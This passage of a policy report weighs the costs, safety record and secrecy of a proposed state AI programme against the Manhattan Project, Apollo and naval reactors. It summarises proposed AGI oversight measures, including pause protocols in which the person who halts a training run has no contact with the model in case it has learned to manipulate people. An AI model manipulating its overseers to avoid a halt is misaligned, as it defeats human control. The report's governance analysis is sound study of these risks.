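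The rich can also resist higher taxes. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2021) studied up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century onward and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent the increase. American technology companies and their owners have such resources.

An AI programme would conscript almost nobody, and the researchers who volunteered would probably be well paid. A commentary from the libertarian group FEE takes Scheve and Stasavage's work to mean that heavy taxes on the rich won't return, because modern warfare no longer needs mass armies. If so, Congress would feel little pressure to choose the surtax over the payroll tax. People could still demand compensation for other sacrifices, such as losing a job to a system the state helped build, or paying more for power while data-centre owners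 collect subsidies. Those sacrifices are smaller than infantry service, so the demands would probably be weaker.

### Future taxpayers

If Congress borrowed the whole cost for five years, the interest in 2031 would be about $80 billion, or roughly $600 for each American household. Much of it would go to other Americans, since they own most of the bonds. Foreigners hold around 30 percent of the federal debt outside government accounts, so about $24 billion a year would leave the country.

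Borrowing can't move the whole burden into the future, because the programme would take engineers and chips away from other uses today. People in 2040 would be worse off mainly if lenders bought government bonds instead of financing houses or factories that would still be in use. They would also inherit whatever the programme had achieved, which might be worth far more than the interest on the debt.

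### Electricity customers

A household's bill covers the electricity itself, the power plants kept available for peak demand, and the power lines. A large data centre can raise the cost of all three. Its demand brings more expensive plants into use, which raises the market price for everyone. It may also need new power lines, and regulators commonly let utilities charge all their customers for them over many years.

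Capacity, the cost of keeping plants ready, is the least familiar part. In some regions the grid operator holds an auction in which plants promise to be available in a future year, and it pays every winner the price bid by the most expensive plant needed. Suppose a region pays 100 plants $30 million each, or $3 billion. Data centres then create a need for five more plants, which raises the price to $50 million each. The data centres pay $250 million, but everyone else now pays $5 billion for the same 100 plants.

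Something like this has happened in PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, 46 percent of the total, according to PJM's independent market monitor. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost came from data centres that hadn't been built yet (Utility Dive, 2026). If some of those never open, customers could pay for plants they didn't need.

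The monitor put the data centres' share for January to July 2026 at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of PJM's wholesale price. If utilities passed that on evenly, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 a month. The figure excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of new power lines.

*What the estimates say*

Until recently, data centres may have lowered household electricity prices. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, at 10 cents each. A data centre buys another 250 million and adds only $10 million to the cost, because most of the wires and power plants are already there. The average price falls to 8.8 cents.

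Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found this effect in American states between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, since developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 federal plan to predict where data centres would go, because data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow highways. They report that doubling a state's data-centre capacity cut household electricity prices by 3.5 percent, though the coefficient behind that figure implies a cut of about 2.4 percent.

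This method could make data centres look better than they are, because states with long highways may also have cheap land for power plants. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. But their finding of no general increase has some support from New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), which compared utility territories and found no statistically significant effect on household bills.

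More recent data point to a small increase in electricity prices. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine of 385 data centres and the 42 utilities serving them. They estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 4 percent of the total rise in those years, and industrial prices by 0.54 cents. The large technology companies' own data centres had no discernible effect, but those that rent space to other businesses did.

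Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres caused $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on four major grids in 2025 and paid 38 percent of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Most of the other $5.13 billion fell on residents. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

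The largest estimate is a forecast for Texas by Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. If developers built all 371 projects they had announced for 2030, which need 38.9 gigawatts, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for the rest. When modelled with the weather of other recent years, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

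These findings conflict less than they seem to. On a grid with spare capacity, a new customer takes nothing from anyone and helps to pay the fixed costs, as in the slump in the electrician example, but a grid short of turbines and transformers is more like the boom. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result. A programme that started in 2027 would meet those limits in much of the country, so the PJM and Texas figures are the better guide, although both come from places with unusually fast data-centre growth.

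The Texas model also shows how hard it is to assign a share of the cost to one programme. The top-up to private spending would buy at most ten gigawatts, about a quarter of the load that Zhou and colleagues studied. In their model, the first quarter of that load raises wholesale prices by 0.67 cents, the middle half by only a further 0.09 cents, and the last quarter by another 0.36 cents. Depending on what companies had already built, ten more gigawatts could cost a Texas household less than $1 a month or nearly $7, before any charge for new power lines.

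*Who has promised to pay*

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI pledged to supply or fund enough new generation for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), companies are to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy they need. The White House says more than 300 organizations have now joined, including governors, utilities and data-centre developers.

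The pledge is not a regulation. Missoula Current reported that a House committee unanimously passed a similar bill, but the bill would only require state regulators to consider making data centres pay their own costs. Some states have gone further. Watten and colleagues cite Kansas, Michigan and Delaware, which have pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for large new customers. These measures protect households if a data centre uses less power than its owner forecast.

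The rules for sharing costs do affect household bills. If Texas excluded data centres when dividing up transmission charges, the modelled household increase would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities already offer data centres special rates and shift the cost of the discounts to the public. Watten and colleagues found no sign of widespread cost-shifting between types of customer, but their state averages could easily hide a few generous contracts.

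Even a pledge that every company kept wouldn't fully protect households, because a data centre that pays its own bill in full can still raise the market price its neighbours pay. When Zhou and colleagues modelled a scenario in which developers could build gas plants beside their data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, still more than half its original size.

### Communities near the sites

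People who live where the state wants to build can lose their homes. In late 1942 and early 1943, the Army cleared about 59,000 acres of Tennessee for Oak Ridge and moved out some 3,000 people, a few of whom had as little as two weeks to leave. At Hanford, in Washington State, about 1,500 residents lost their farms and towns, and the Wanapum people lost fishing and wintering grounds on the Columbia River. Some of the farmers went to court and won more than the Army had offered.

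At Los Alamos, the Army took over a boys' boarding school and the land of a few dozen Hispanic homesteading families, and paid the families much less per acre than the school. In 2004, Congress set up a $10 million fund for the families' heirs. Low payments saved the government very little. The land for Oak Ridge cost about $2.6 million, a little over 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, so the Army could have paid the owners three times as much without noticeably raising the total.

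An AI programme would need much less land. Even the largest data-centre campuses cover thousands of acres rather than tens of thousands, and a federal programme could use old weapons sites such as Savannah River. Developers usually buy from willing sellers, but neighbours get no say in the sale. Farm Action's *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs* argues that farmland prices begin to reflect what developers might pay, so new farmers can't afford land. The group campaigns against such developments, but its reasoning is sound. Higher prices make farmers who own land richer but may force those who rent to leave. Power lines are closer to the wartime cases, because utilities can often take a strip of land by compulsory purchase.

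Water is another source of conflict, since many data centres cool their servers by evaporation. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the public water supply in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city dropped a lawsuit to keep the figure from a newspaper. Other cooling systems use far less water but more electricity, so they shift part of the burden from local water users to everyone on the grid.

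State tax exemptions for data centres affect residents unequally. Virginia gave up about $928 million in fiscal 2023 by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax, according to the state legislature's auditors. Loudoun County, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in property tax from them and has been able to lower the rate for homeowners. Residents elsewhere in Virginia help pay for the exemption but get little of that property tax revenue.

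A federal data centre could be worse for its host county than a private one, because local governments can't tax federal property. A county that taxed a private $38 billion data centre at 1 percent of its value would collect $380 million in the first year. If the data centre were federal, the county would receive only what Congress chose to pay in place of the tax.

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber found that data centres are not systematically located in poorer or less white communities, whereas polluting industries often end up in poor neighbourhoods. They expect future disputes to concentrate in the least densely populated places. This is compatible with the Cornell finding about rural bills, since a household can pay for a data centre many miles away. An extra $200 a year for electricity also takes a larger share of a low income, at 1 percent of $20,000 but 0.1 percent of $200,000.

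### Workers, phone buyers and shareholders

People who lose their jobs to AI would bear a cost that doesn't appear in any budget. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less several years later. An AI programme would be responsible only for losses it caused or brought forward, since companies are automating work anyway. If the programme displaced 100,000 people earning $60,000 each, and their pay fell by 25 percent, together they would lose $1.5 billion a year.

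Phone and computer buyers would pay through dearer memory, and those who can afford only the cheapest models would suffer most.

Shareholders could easily gain more than they paid. If half of the $390 billion top-up paid for data centres that companies would have built anyway, their owners would gain $195 billion. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, by Bostrom's figures. They would receive about $105 billion of that gain if ownership of these companies followed the same pattern and foreigners owned none of the shares. Under the income surtax, the top 1 percent of earners, many of them the same people, would pay about $156 billion towards the programme. Under the payroll tax they would pay only a small fraction of that, and the top-up would move money from wage earners to investors. If the public owned shares in the companies, some of the gain would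 return to taxpayers.

The table shows whether each group would pay if the government used taxes, debt or a loan guarantee. "Any" means that the group would pay however the government raised the money. For a state developer or a purchase, a guarantee means that a public corporation borrows the money and the Treasury promises to repay the loan if the corporation can't.

| Group | Top-up to private spending | State developer | Purchase of a developer |
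|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income taxpayers | Tax, mainly with an income surtax | Tax, mainly with an income surtax | Tax, mainly with an income surtax |
| Lower-income taxpayers | Tax, mainly with a payroll tax | Tax, mainly with a payroll tax | Tax, mainly with a payroll tax |
| Future taxpayers | Debt; guarantee if borrowers default | Debt; guarantee if it can't repay | Debt or guarantee, if the company loses value |
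| Electricity customers | Any | Any | None, as it adds no data centres |
| Host communities | Any, less local taxes received | Any, with little or no property tax | None at first |
| Buyers of electronics | Any | Any | None at first |
| Displaced workers | Any, if it speeds up automation | Any, if it speeds up automation | Any, if it speeds up automation |
| Shareholders | Tax, if it falls on profits; guarantee if projects fail; otherwise they gain | Tax, if it falls on profits; suppliers' owners gain | Tax, if it falls on profits; sellers receive the price |

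## How did earlier programmes handle safety?

A national programme can harm the health of people who work in it or live near it. Its budget seldom accounts for this harm. When governments do compensate the victims, they often do so decades later, out of another generation's taxes.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project took radiation seriously by the standards of its time. Its health division, which began in Chicago in 1942, set exposure limits, and workers wore film badges that recorded their dose. In August 1944 Louis Hempelmann, head of the Los Alamos health group, wrote to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, about the hazards of plutonium, a new metal that nobody had yet handled in quantity. His memo is a source for the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton set up to investigate the government's past conduct.

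Los Alamos was much less careful with its criticality experiments, which measured how close an assembly of plutonium was to a runaway chain reaction. A physicist would place blocks around a plutonium ball by hand. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the ball, and one block too many could set off a lethal burst of radiation. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian dropped a block onto the ball, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold up half of a beryllium shell over the same ball. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947, included both accidents in a table, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971). The table gives the same cause for both ("hand stacking reflector") and lists no physical damage.

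The physicist Robert Wilson had already warned Oppenheimer. Shortly before the first bomb test, in July 1945, he found that colleagues had been stacking cubes with their radiation counter off. When the counter came back on, it showed that the stack was close to criticality. Wilson complained furiously to Oppenheimer but had to leave for the test site the next day and let the matter drop, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). He later thought he might have saved both men by pursuing it.

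The schedule clearly got in the way of that warning. It is a weaker excuse for the accidents, because Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's and nine months before Slotin's. The physicists were still using improvised wartime methods. Los Alamos halted criticality work after Slotin's death, according to the Nuclear Museum, and later ran such experiments by remote control, a precaution that would have cost the project very little a year earlier.

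Some of the worst conduct came from safety research. To protect plutonium workers, doctors wanted to estimate how much of the metal was in a person's body from the amount excreted in urine and faeces. They worked out the relationship by injecting hospital patients. Between 1945 and 1947 researchers injected 18 people with plutonium, 6 with uranium and 5 with polonium. None could expect any medical benefit, and ACHRE concluded that most probably never knew this. It judged the experiments unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium injections, for which the patients reportedly volunteered.

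ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, though several patients lived long enough to be at risk of cancer from it. The uranium study at Rochester was meant to find the smallest dose that did detectable damage, and reportedly found it in the sixth patient. Researchers could have asked for volunteers, and people later wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission offering themselves, so wartime urgency doesn't explain the deception. The results still help to protect nuclear workers, so other people benefited from the risk to the patients. Officials kept the injections secret, apparently because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity.

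In December 1949 the commission and the military deliberately released radioactive gas from Hanford to practise detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford normally let fuel cool for about 90 days before dissolving it, by which time less than a two-thousandth of the iodine remained. For the test, known as the Green Run, operators waited only 16 days, when a quarter remained. GAO found that the operators had intentionally relaxed some of the usual safety procedures and released a total of almost 28,000 curies of radioactive material. Reporters and local residents discovered the test in documents that the Energy Department released in 1986, according to ACHRE.

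Hanford's ordinary production released far more iodine-131 than the Green Run. The National Academies' *IV. Objectives and Goals of HEDR* puts the site's releases from 1944 to 1947 at 685,000 curies, compared with about 8,000 in the Green Run. During the war, operators had shortened the cooling period because Los Alamos needed plutonium quickly, so schedule pressure did contribute in this case, and the neighbours bore the risk. They later sued the companies that had run Hanford, in a case that lasted from 1991 to 2015. Taxpayers covered the companies' legal costs because the government had promised to protect its contractors from such claims.

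### Kyshtym and Apollo 1

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, Mayak, in a hurry to match the American bomb. From 1949 its managers poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied villages downstream with drinking water. They later stored the most dangerous waste in water-cooled steel tanks. The cooling system of one tank failed and nobody repaired it. On 29 September 1957 the waste dried out and exploded with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT, spreading about 2 million curies of radioactivity over the countryside. The accident is known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town.

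The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area, some of them only after a year or more, and did not admit the accident until 1989. Villagers lost their homes and animals, and soldiers and prisoners did much of the clean-up. Mayak's builders had put production first and left waste for later, and they had installed cooling pipes and instruments that were very hard to repair. The explosion came eight years after the first Soviet bomb test, so no single deadline caused it.

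NASA had inspectors, formal reviews and a public reputation to protect, but three astronauts still died in a ground test. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the launch of the first crewed Apollo flight, which was less than four weeks away, when a fire broke out in their cabin. An electrical fault probably started it. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and a lot of flammable nylon and Velcro. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had rated the test as non-hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel, so it had no fire or medical teams standing by.

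Several people had seen parts of the danger. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, the general who directed Apollo, sharply criticized North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, for poor and late work. In August 1966 the crew complained about the flammable material, and the spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, told his staff to have it removed. An executive at General Electric wrote to Shea about the risk of fire in September, but much of the material was still there in January. The spacecraft had arrived in Florida with 113 planned engineering changes unfinished, so the schedule almost certainly contributed to the fire. Managers had also grown used to pure oxygen, which had worked in every earlier American spacecraft.

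NASA then stopped crewed flights for 20 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material and used a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen on the launch pad. Congress created a safety panel to advise the agency. Shea lost his post, and Grissom's widow sued North American and settled for $350,000. Apollo still reached the Moon before Kennedy's deadline at the end of 1969, which suggests the schedule had room for the repairs all along.

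### The clean-up bill

Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Wright's department is still cleaning up contamination from the original project. At the end of September 2025, it expected to pay $538.6 billion for contaminated sites, about four-fifths of the federal total, according to the Treasury Department's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026). That is 11 to 18 times what the Manhattan Project cost ($30–50 billion in today's prices).

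Most of the contamination comes from the much larger weapons industry that grew up during the Cold War, so it is unfair to compare the clean-up with the cost of the Manhattan Project alone. A better comparison is the cost of building all American nuclear warheads and bombs between 1940 and 1996, which a Brookings study put at about $409 billion in 1996 dollars, or roughly $850 billion today. The remaining clean-up would add more than 60 percent to that. Some of the contamination does result from wartime haste. The Army stored Hanford's liquid waste in tanks with a single steel wall as a stopgap, and dozens of these and later tanks of the same design have probably leaked.

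The federal government's total environmental liability rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Consumer prices nearly doubled in that time, so the real increase was about 60 percent. The cleanup could continue until 2122. GAO thinks setting more of Hanford's waste in grout, a kind of cement, could save up to $210 billion, over four times the cost of the original project. The cleanup estimates are also shaky, since auditors could not vouch for those at Hanford, Savannah River and two other operations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Financial Statement Audit*.

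People who became ill had to wait for Congress to compensate them. Families living downwind of the Nevada bomb tests sued the government and won in 1984, but an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the government was immune from such claims. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, more than 40 years after the first uranium miners and test witnesses were exposed. The government had approved $2.74 billion for claims received before July 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026).

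The law lapsed in 2024, and Silversmith reported that the government accepted no claims after 10 June of that year. Congress revived and widened the programme in July 2025, and it now also covers people who fell ill after living near certain Manhattan Project waste. By 17 November 2026 it had awarded over $1 billion more, on about 14,000 of the 67,000 new claims, according to the Justice Department (2026). If the other 53,000 succeeded at the same average of about $71,000, they would cost a further $3.8 billion. Congress provided $2.18 billion for fiscal 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2028, according to OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund*.

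A separate programme for people who worked in the nuclear weapons industry has been much more expensive. *Department of Labor’s Presentation* (Hanauer, 2026) reports that it had paid $32.98 billion by August 2026, half of it in medical bills. Together the two programmes have paid about $37 billion, which is within the range for the cost of the whole Manhattan Project in today's prices, though again most of the workers came after the project.

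The legal history of earlier programmes is more relevant to AI than their environmental record, because data centres leave behind nothing like Hanford's tanks of radioactive waste. People harmed by a private developer's model can sue the company. A state project might share the government's immunity, leaving victims to depend on Congress for compensation, or it might promise to cover its contractors' losses, in which case taxpayers would pay for the contractors' mistakes.

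### Why the Navy's reactors did better

The US Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a reactor accident. It also worked under Cold War pressure, so pressure alone can't explain the other programmes' failures. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's reactor programme and ran it for three decades, had unusual power to stop work. His representatives in the shipyards reported to him, not to the managers whose schedules they might delay. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst on the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, during a dockside test. Investigators found that the builders had used the wrong kind of pipe and could not tell where else they had installed it. Rickover had all the suspect pipe replaced, although this delayed the submarine.

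Those representatives also understood the machinery. Rickover interviewed officers himself before admitting them to the programme. His successors have been engineers who serve for eight years, far longer than most admirals stay in one job, so a director who approves a poor design will probably still be in the job when it causes trouble.

The same office is also responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, which GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) calls "cradle-to-grave". At Hanford, by contrast, the people who chose the tanks had left long before others had to budget for the leaks. The naval programme estimates its clean-up liability at Energy Department sites at $6.5 billion, about 1 percent of the department's total. This small share is weak evidence of better management, because the naval programme never had to make plutonium for thousands of bombs.

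The naval programme's caution also costs money. The programme estimated that demolishing one old prototype reactor in Idaho would cost $870 million, but the department's clean-up office did it for about $117 million. Officials credited most of the expected savings to experienced contractors, but they also told GAO that their earlier safety rules had been stricter than demolition required. A reactor that works as designed can also still leave a submarine in danger. When USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, its reactor had probably shut down as designed, and the crew could not restart it in time. Rickover shortened the restart procedure afterwards.

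The Navy mostly built improved versions of one basic design, and its engineers knew what a reactor failure would look like. AI developers replace their models every few months and can't yet test reliably for the failures they fear most. The Navy's example is therefore more useful for deciding who should be able to stop a project than for working out how they would know when to stop it.

### Seven features for a state AGI project

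In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what would make a single American project less dangerous if the government decided to run one, but takes no position on whether it should. The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with an unspecified number of experts in AI safety and governance, and on precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing. The safety features it proposes are informed suggestions that nobody has tried together. The table compares them with the cases above.

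| Feature | What it would involve | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report risks at set intervals, after large increases in computing and when a model shows a listed ability | Wilson's complaint, which went no further |
| Pause protocols | Technical staff can halt a training run; longer halts need senior approval | Rickover's pipes |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts have legal power to refuse large training runs and risky internal uses | Apollo's safety panel, which could only advise |
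| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work; another only estimates the danger | The "non-hazardous" rating before the Apollo 1 fire |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the development teams track rivals and plan for crises | Wartime fears of a German bomb, which was never close |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | The Green Run, which sought to detect Soviet production |
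| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI researchers and how far they speed up the work | None |

The pause protocols are the most detailed. A worried engineer would ask a designated colleague to stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have to justify the halt within an hour, and the board would decide on any long halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to stop a run. Allowing staff only to request a pause would reduce that risk but might be too slow in an emergency.

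Before each major stage, the developers would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. This reverses the burden of proof in Apollo, where engineers worried about fire had to show that something was wrong.

The plan would do a fairly good job of reproducing the Navy's power to stop work. Technical competence would be harder to reproduce, because specialists disagree about what counts as expertise in AI risk. The plan mostly leaves out responsibility for the product over its whole life. The geopolitics division would plan for a stolen model, but the seven features barely cover who would be responsible for a model that caused harm years after its release.

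The paper also accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's, so following its rules would probably mean pausing. A programme that Congress funded to win a race would find a pause very hard to accept, and might weaken the rules instead.

### Would one state project be safer?

Aschenbrenner argued that a single project could be more cautious than competing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead. A single project could apply the same limits to everyone in the country. Like Aschenbrenner, RAND researchers doubt that companies without government help could keep a determined foreign state from stealing their models.

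In 2026, however, two leading companies slowed down without the government taking them over. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Amodei, whereas NASA stopped only after three deaths.

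These decisions show that companies can be cautious despite competition, but not that they will be cautious enough. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both companies chose their own terms and can change them. The outside auditors and board committees in the September accord could make changing the terms more awkward, but they don't have the legal power that Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board.

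A state project would still be racing, but against China instead of other American companies. Kennedy's deadline for the Moon landing shows how a president can turn a technical schedule into a national promise, which makes any delay a political defeat. The project would probably also lose some outside checks. Today a researcher who distrusts one company's safety work can leave for another, customers can compare models, and regulators have no product of their own to defend. In a single secret project, an engineer who found a problem might be able to report it only to people responsible for meeting the deadline.

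The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that government ownership alone would make AI safer, since the government owned Hanford and Los Alamos. It also owned the Navy's programme, but there the people responsible for safety could stop the work. A single AI project would have a fair chance of being safer than the companies' efforts if, before a president announced a target date, Congress gave an independent board the power to stop work. If the board came later or could only advise, relying on the companies' voluntary delays might well be safer, because one developer can stop without halting the whole national effort.

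## What did secrecy achieve, and what did it cost?

Supporters of a secret AI project would accept less outside scrutiny if secrecy stopped a rival from catching up. The Manhattan Project is the best evidence on whether secrecy can do that. In March 1942 Roosevelt sent Vannevar Bush a note demanding "absolute secrecy" (reproduced in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*). Officials came to read the note as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

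### How the Manhattan Project kept its secrets

Physicists began by censoring their own fission research, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. Groves then imposed compartmentalization, under which each worker learned only what the job required. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and only he knew about the whole project, according to the Nuclear Museum. At Oak Ridge, young women spent their shifts keeping dial needles within a set range without knowing they were enriching uranium.

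The Army built Los Alamos on a remote plateau because it thought universities leaked secrets. Security officers there read letters and listened to telephone calls, and the government's censorship office asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy.

Clearances were the weakest part of the system. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy, arguing that scientists who already knew the subject were safer inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it. Compton went on to direct the Chicago laboratory where Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction. The screening also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born Communist and the project's most damaging spy, who arrived with the British delegation after British officials had vouched for him.

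### What other countries learned

Germany learned very little about the Manhattan Project. In February 1945 the FBI was running a radio station that German intelligence believed was its own, and Berlin used it to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how they shielded their laboratories. Hanford's reactors, which used graphite instead of heavy water, were already producing plutonium. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, writes that such basic questions so late in the war are perhaps the best sign of German ignorance. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first suggested that some "dilettante" had bluffed the Americans. Japan seems to have learned just as little, though the evidence is thinner.

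Secrecy deserves only part of the credit. The Allies had thoroughly penetrated Germany's spy networks, and German physicists were so sure they were ahead that they hardly looked for an Allied bomb project. Germany had also decided during the war not to make a serious attempt at a bomb. Secrecy may have mattered most by giving German leaders no reason to reconsider that decision.

The Soviet Union learned a great deal despite the secrecy. In October 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed, a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was possible. The following year the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody in the West was publishing on fission, and correctly guessed that the research had become secret.

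Fuchs, the machinist David Greenglass and the 19-year-old physicist Theodore Hall all passed information from Los Alamos to Soviet agents. Historians later identified a fourth spy there, the engineer Oscar Seborer (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Despite their surveillance, Groves's security officers caught none of the Los Alamos spies (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

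### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium design that Fuchs had described. Fuchs also warned that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest kind of bomb. Soviet scientists could not have discovered this themselves at the time, because they had no plutonium to test.

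In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates that spies had saved the Soviet programme about two years. The New York Review of Books more cautiously credits information on how to work plutonium metal with saving months of trial and error. Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in September 1951, two years after testing their copy of the American bomb, which fits the higher estimate. But they might have finished their own design sooner if they had not had to build the copy first.

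In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview*, Wellerstein doubts that the spies saved the Soviet project much time. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected that the stolen information was a trap. He set separate teams to work on the same problem without telling them about each other, and had his scientists repeat the American experiments. The project also lacked uranium. If a country will have a bomb design in 1947 but no plutonium until 1949, stealing the design a year earlier doesn't get it a bomb any sooner.

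The historian David Holloway puts more weight on espionage. In the same museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, he says Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, but more slowly. He also reports that the 100 tons of uranium oxide Soviet investigators found in Germany saved about a year on their first experimental reactor. A reasonable estimate is therefore that espionage saved the Soviet program between several months and two years.

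Groves partly caused the shortage of uranium. He had secretly secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. This probably delayed the Soviet Union more than hiding the bomb's design did, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. The closest equivalent for AI is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Chips are much harder to replace than uranium ore, though China is trying to make its own.

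Secrecy also misled the Americans. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who knew fewer secrets, publicly estimated five years in 1946. Gordin finds that, more generally, the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. Most experts didn't know about the uranium monopoly, so they couldn't challenge Groves's faith in it. But the physicists were partly lucky. Problems with industry and uranium did slow the Soviet project, as Groves expected, but nobody had allowed for how ruthlessly Stalin would drive it.

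### What secrecy cost the scientists

Scientists at Los Alamos fought compartmentalization from the start. The laboratory's director, Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where they could discuss problems outside their own work, and in June 1943 he wrote a policy that compromised between their wishes and Groves's. Shapin (2021) judges in *Loose Talk* that Oppenheimer won the dispute.

Oppenheimer's looser rules let the spies Fuchs and Hall learn more than their own jobs required. But in 1944 the laboratory had to redesign its plutonium bomb, which meant combining the work of experts in explosives, metals and the physics of shock waves. Strict limits on sharing information would probably have slowed that work. The size of the delay is unknown, because no comparable laboratory did the same work under Groves's rules.

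Secrecy at Oak Ridge created a safety risk. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that managers there knew roughly how much enriched uranium would make a bomb, but the Army had not told them that a far smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. After a visitor from Los Alamos noticed how they were handling the solution, Feynman went to explain the danger so that they could redesign the plant.

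### Eleven thousand secret inventions

The best measure of the harm secrecy did comes from ordinary inventors. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. The office did so for more than 11,000 applications during the war, or about one in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The orders covered inventions including radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Inventors could not appeal, and a later amendment set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for violating an order.

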